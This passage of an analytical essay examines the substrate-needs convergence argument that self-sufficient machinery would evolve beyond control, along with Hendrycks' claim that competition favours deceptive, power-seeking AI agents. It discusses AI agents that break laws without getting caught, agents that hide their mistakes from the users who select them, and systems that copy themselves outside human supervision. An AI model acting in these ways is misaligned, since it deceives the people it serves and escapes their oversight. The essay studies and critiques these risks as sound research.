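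Design can spread an improvement much faster than selection can. Suppose one furnace in a thousand has the thicker lining, and plants with it build 10 per cent more successors in each generation. Selection alone would take about 72 generations to spread the lining to half of all furnaces. If someone notices the benefit and changes the drawings, every new furnace has the lining in the next generation.

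*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general mathematical model. In this model, natural selection can be extremely slow if the better-adapted line starts out rare. Adaptation is faster when parents pass on what they have learned, as the programs in Anthropic's tests did by leaving notes for their copies. It is faster still when the system also generates and chooses new variants itself, provided it learns well enough.

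Mistakes can spread in the same way. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes how a local failure can become a lasting risk when an AI system passes it on to its successors. It recommends independent checks before each update and records that let people undo a bad one. A system that can do engineering should still have little trouble accumulating improvements by design, but unintended accumulation is much harder to assess.

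### Substrate-needs convergence

Landry's theory of substrate-needs convergence concerns this unintended kind. Remmelt and Will Petillo have tried to explain the theory to a wider audience. A substrate is the physical material a system is made of, such as silicon and metal for a computer or living tissue for a person. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, limits it to AI systems that form fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems, so the theory assumes the first four steps.

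Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the argument in nine steps, and Remmelt's *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* gives a longer version. The argument has five main premises.

1. Parts wear out, so machinery that maintains itself must make replacements.
2. The parts, and the programs they hold, vary.
3. Variants whose effects promote their own upkeep and production become more common.
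4. No controller can track and correct every effect, so some of these variants escape control.
5. Machines and living things need different conditions, so the surviving variants shift the environment towards what machines need.

Therefore, self-sufficient machinery would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, whatever goals its designers gave it.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, since every chip and bearing eventually fails. For premise 2, Remmelt counts any stable arrangement inside the machinery as "code", including both the shape of a circuit and the program that runs on it. Manufacturing is never perfectly uniform, and programs that learn from different data come to differ.

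A smelter can illustrate premise 3. Suppose smelters clean their exhaust with filters, which use power and need replacing. One smelter's control program learns to run its fans so that the exhaust bypasses the filter for part of the day. That smelter then produces slightly more metal, so the plants it supplies finish their successors sooner. Each new smelter copies its program from an existing one nearby. After enough generations, most smelters bypass their filters, although no person or machine intended to pollute more.

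Premise 4 concerns why nobody would correct this. In Remmelt's account, a controller has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will happen next, compare the result with what people want, and correct any difference. But sensors miss things and models leave things out. Petillo adds that some systems are much easier to predict than others. Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas without following its atoms, because the atoms' movements average out. But if three bodies orbit each other, a tiny error in their starting positions eventually ruins any forecast of their paths. If a worldwide industry is more like the three bodies, any controller will fail to predict some of its effects.

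In the theory, premise 5 is based on the heat and toxic chemicals used in chip making and the wide range of conditions that hardware can withstand. Human industry also damages its surroundings, but people, unlike such machinery, depend on other living things and so have a reason to limit the damage.

### How long selection would take

In *The Control Problem*, Remmelt reports Landry's estimate that selection among the parts of self-sufficient machinery would cause extinction throughout the ecosystem in less than 500 years. In a later essay, Remmelt writes "at most hundreds of years". Life took more than three billion years to produce a species capable of anything similar, but Remmelt gives four reasons to expect machinery to evolve faster. It would start with abilities taken from people, copy programs in milliseconds and replace hardware in weeks. It would also change its surroundings in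 larger steps, because the present Earth is far from what would suit it.

These are good reasons to expect evolution to be faster than in biology, but they don't establish how much faster. A process that took ten million years would also be much faster than one that took three billion. Remmelt acknowledges that he hasn't calculated a rate. Landry and the researcher Anders Sandberg planned to go through some of the reasoning at a workshop, but they got distracted by other discussions.

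The only numerical support is a trend in energy use. According to Remmelt, technology's energy use has followed an exponential curve fairly closely for about 1,000 years, and continuing that curve would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. That would require roughly 120,000 times the world's present energy use, or a doubling about every 24 years. At that rate, the whole world would have used less than 4 watts in 1026, far less than a single water mill produced, so one steady curve can't fit both the past thousand years and the forecast. The trend also can't show whether selection is responsible, because deliberate growth would produce the same heat.

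If a variant multiplies faster than its rivals by a constant fraction *s* each generation, it takes 2 × ln 99 / ln(1 + *s*) generations to go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent. The table converts this into years to show what the estimate would require.

| Time between generations | 3% advantage | 10% advantage | Twofold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 24 years | 7 years | 1 year |
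| One year | 311 years | 96 years | 13 years |
| Twenty years | 6,200 years | 1,900 years | 265 years |

Four weeks might be realistic for small parts that an industry replaces often. Twenty years is more realistic for whole plants, once the industry has filled the available space and builds only to replace worn-out plants. So 500 years is possible for fast-changing parts or for variants with very large advantages, but not for a slightly better plant. The table also covers the spread of only one variant, and making the planet uninhabitable would probably take many variants.

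Remmelt objects to calculations that assume a variant's advantage stays constant. The gene behind sickle cell disease, for example, protects some carriers where malaria is common but is harmful elsewhere. He also points out that programs can pass directly between existing machines, without waiting for a new generation. Both points are correct, and both affect the estimate. Direct copying could spread a variant in a day, while a variant whose advantage changes could spread for a century and then disappear.

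Deliberate growth could be dangerous long before selection among factories had much effect. At one doubling a year, a solar-powered industry would run out of land within a decade.

### How accurately the machinery must copy

Selection can preserve an improvement only if copying is accurate enough. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out a condition for this in 1971, now called the error threshold. Suppose the best version of something has *L* elements, copies each one independently with a chance *u* of error, and reproduces *σ* times as fast as versions with errors. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − *u*)ᴸ, so the best version persists only if

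*σ*(1 − *u*)ᴸ > 1, which is approximately *u* < ln *σ* / *L*.

With 10,000 elements and a twofold advantage, the limit is 0.693 / 10,000, or about 7 errors per 100,000 elements copied. At 10 errors per 100,000, only 37 per cent of copies are perfect. The best version reproduces twice as fast as the others, so it makes 0.74 perfect copies for every copy another version makes, and it dies out. At 5 errors per 100,000, 61 per cent of copies are perfect, and the best version settles at about 21 per cent of the population. A smaller advantage requires much more accurate copying. If the best version were only 1 per cent faster, the limit would be about 1 error per million.

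The condition assumes that any error removes a copy's whole advantage and that later errors never repair earlier ones. It differs from von Neumann's complexity threshold, which concerns how complicated a machine must be to build another machine as complicated as itself.

According to *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, DNA copying has an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 before proofreading and repair, and at most 1 in 10 billion afterwards. If the original sequence has a twofold advantage over its mutated copies, selection could maintain about 69,000 elements at the first rate and about 7 billion at the second. Living things therefore needed error correction to become complicated, but they still make enough errors to evolve.

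Computers copy more accurately than this. With a twofold advantage, the 272 billion bits that would describe NASA's lunar factory could tolerate about 2.5 errors per trillion bits. Makers of ordinary hard drives typically specify at most one unrecoverable error per 100 trillion bits read. At that rate, about one copy in 370 would contain an error. The system could detect nearly all of these bad copies with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, and copy the file again if the copy's checksum differed from the original's. With a 256-bit checksum, the chance of missing a random error is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

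Factories are less exact, but most of their errors last only one generation. If the machine shop cuts a gear slightly too large, the error doesn't carry over to the next gear, because the shop works from a drawing rather than from the old gear. This is another advantage of von Neumann's choice to copy a description instead of the machine itself.

Some errors can still pass from one machine to the next, since a lathe with a crooked guide may cut crooked guides for other lathes. If each lathe adds one micrometre of error and passes on half of its total, the error never exceeds two micrometres. If each lathe passes on all of its error instead, the total could reach 50 micrometres after 50 generations. Measuring each new lathe against an outside standard, such as the wavelength of a laser, would stop the build-up.

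Inspection also keeps faulty parts out of new plants. Suppose a plant has 10,000 parts and the machine shop makes one in 2,000 incorrectly. Without inspection, only about one plant in 150 would have no faulty parts. If inspectors caught and replaced 95 per cent of the faulty parts, 78 per cent of plants would have none. For parts whose faults pass to the next generation, inspection would reduce the error rate from well above the threshold to well below it.

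Accurate copying and inspection therefore prevent a design from decaying, but they also remove most of the accidental variation that selection needs. Learning can restore variation. If each new smelter copies its program from an existing smelter, it also copies the habits that smelter has learned, and a checksum preserves these as faithfully as the original program. Selection then has plenty of differences to act on, and inheritance is almost perfect. But if every new smelter starts from the same fixed program, a habit such as bypassing the filter disappears with the machine that learned it.

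### Whether a controller could suppress selection

Some of Remmelt's readers rejected premises 2 and 3. One argued that people already copy software accurately on an enormous scale without losing control of it, and another asked what it would mean for a single AI system to evolve. Remmelt replied that such a system would be a changing population of parts. He argues that ruling out evolution requires assuming that none of quadrillions of variants ever has an advantage.

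This is a good argument that some selection would occur, but not that it would matter. In a population of 1,000 plants, ordinary accidents would outweigh an advantage of one part in a million. A central plan could also make an advantage irrelevant. If the plan calls for ten new smelters of a standard type, a smelter that produces extra metal would not have more descendants as a result.

Petillo's readers mostly argued about premise 4, and several agreed that it is the main point in dispute. Petillo writes that proving it is beyond the scope of his essay, which aims only to show that the argument is plausible. When a reader asked where to find the proof, Remmelt answered that people would first need to spend time understanding the premises. That may be true, but the claim of impossibility still rests on informal arguments.

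A reader commenting on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* objected that small errors do not have to compound. People run many complicated systems with very low failure rates, partly by keeping backups, and a more intelligent system should be better at this. Sandberg says in a Future of Life Institute podcast that once error rates are low enough, combining several unreliable processes can produce a much more reliable one. If three independent checkers are each wrong 1 per cent of the time, a majority of them is wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. The improvement is smaller if the checkers tend to make the same mistakes, as copies of one model often do.

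Remmelt accepts that backups work well for flipped bits, and for aircraft whose software does not keep changing. A flipped bit is easy to correct because it can be compared with a reference copy. Other errors depend on context. A filter that blocks the word "kill" would also block a sentence about killing a bill in parliament. A system that keeps learning has no reference copy of what it ought to become. Its controller would have to keep learning too, and would then need a controller of its own.

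A longer reply in the same discussion cites the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight. Boeing and its regulator both had inspection procedures, and two earlier crashes had given them strong reason to be careful, but small lapses still combined into a serious failure. The example shows that control sometimes fails without showing that failures accumulate. Regulators grounded similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them, so the fault did not spread to later aircraft. This kind of correction only works if people survive the first failure and notice it.

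Suppressing selection also seems to require less of a controller than Premise 4 assumes. A farmer can't predict everything a cow will do but can still decide which cows breed. Similarly, a controller could limit what machinery inherits without tracking all its effects. If the controller built every new plant from a protected set of drawings and programs, untested changes would last no longer than the machines they arose in.

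Remmelt argues that a system with such tight limits could not adapt well enough to become fully autonomous. One possible compromise, suggested by one of his readers, is a fixed central controller that manages adaptable systems. In the five plants, each mine's controller could learn to handle the local clay, while new mines received only the changes that had passed a test. Selection could still favour changes that pass the test but cause harm it doesn't measure.

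Remmelt is more convincing about which controls would last. He compares the limits that people impose on machinery to a faulty immune system that attacks healthy gut bacteria, and expects selection to remove those limits. Whether selection would remove a control depends on whom it protects. Inspecting bearings protects the machinery, so plants that stopped doing it would soon break down and leave fewer successors. An exhaust filter protects people but reduces the plant's output, so plants without one would have an advantage. Selection would therefore tend to preserve error correction and erode safeguards that benefit only people, unless something outside the competition kept those safeguards in place.

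Premise 5 is weaker than it first appears, because different needs don't have to conflict. A furnace can be extremely hot inside without heating the countryside, and one reader asked why the machinery could not keep its core in orbit. But machines and people would both use land, energy and water, and a growing industry could use too much of them even if it never needed a hotter planet.

### Wild selection or domestication

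Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes a better-known argument that does not require self-sufficient machinery. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour AI agents that deceive people and seek power. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, they must pass on their characteristics, and some variants must spread faster than others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also applies these conditions to AI.

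In Hendrycks' main example, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things that are illegal, so it tends to win business, and other companies copy it. He thinks AI could eventually go through several generations within minutes, and millions or billions within a human lifetime. That might be possible for programs on existing computers, but factories would reproduce far more slowly.

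Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's three conditions, yet has produced many meek and obedient animals. Aggressive dogs often leave no descendants because people decide which dogs breed. By this standard AI is still domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise expects people to decide, at least at first, which AI systems receive computing power and therefore which lineages grow.

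Domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. But Boudry and Friederich argue that competition need not favour selfishness, and point out that flying and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries. They accept that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and its developers understand little of how it works. Plant breeders also had a limited understanding of their crops before modern genetics, and they occasionally produced poisonous potatoes.

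The comparison with aviation works only for faults that people can see. Passengers notice when an airline's planes crash, but customers might not notice that an AI agent hides its mistakes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how developers and users select agents by discarding those that perform badly, which would also favour agents that only appeared to perform well. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI system that conceals its selfishness must already be selfish, so selection does not explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair objection to Hendrycks, but the danger would remain if training had produced the selfishness some other way.

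They do agree with Hendrycks that natural selection could make AI systems dangerous if the systems began copying themselves without human supervision. Such systems would "go feral", like farm animals that escape and breed in the wild. Machinery that had completed the first four steps would be able to copy itself in this way, and would remain domesticated only if people still decided which plants it built. The comparison with dogs is therefore a good argument about today's AI market, but gives little reassurance about the machinery Landry has in mind.

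For feral systems, Boudry and Friederich also argue that an intelligent AI system would probably plan its own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. This argument could hold on the loose reading of the claim about narrow AI, because a general model could notice an unwanted trend and change the drawings, though its plans might still be bad for people. On the strict reading, no component could plan like this. Narrow modules with fixed programs would give selection very little to act on, but if they learned and passed on what they learned, selection could lead most of the smelters to stop filtering their exhaust, and no module would have the job of noticing.
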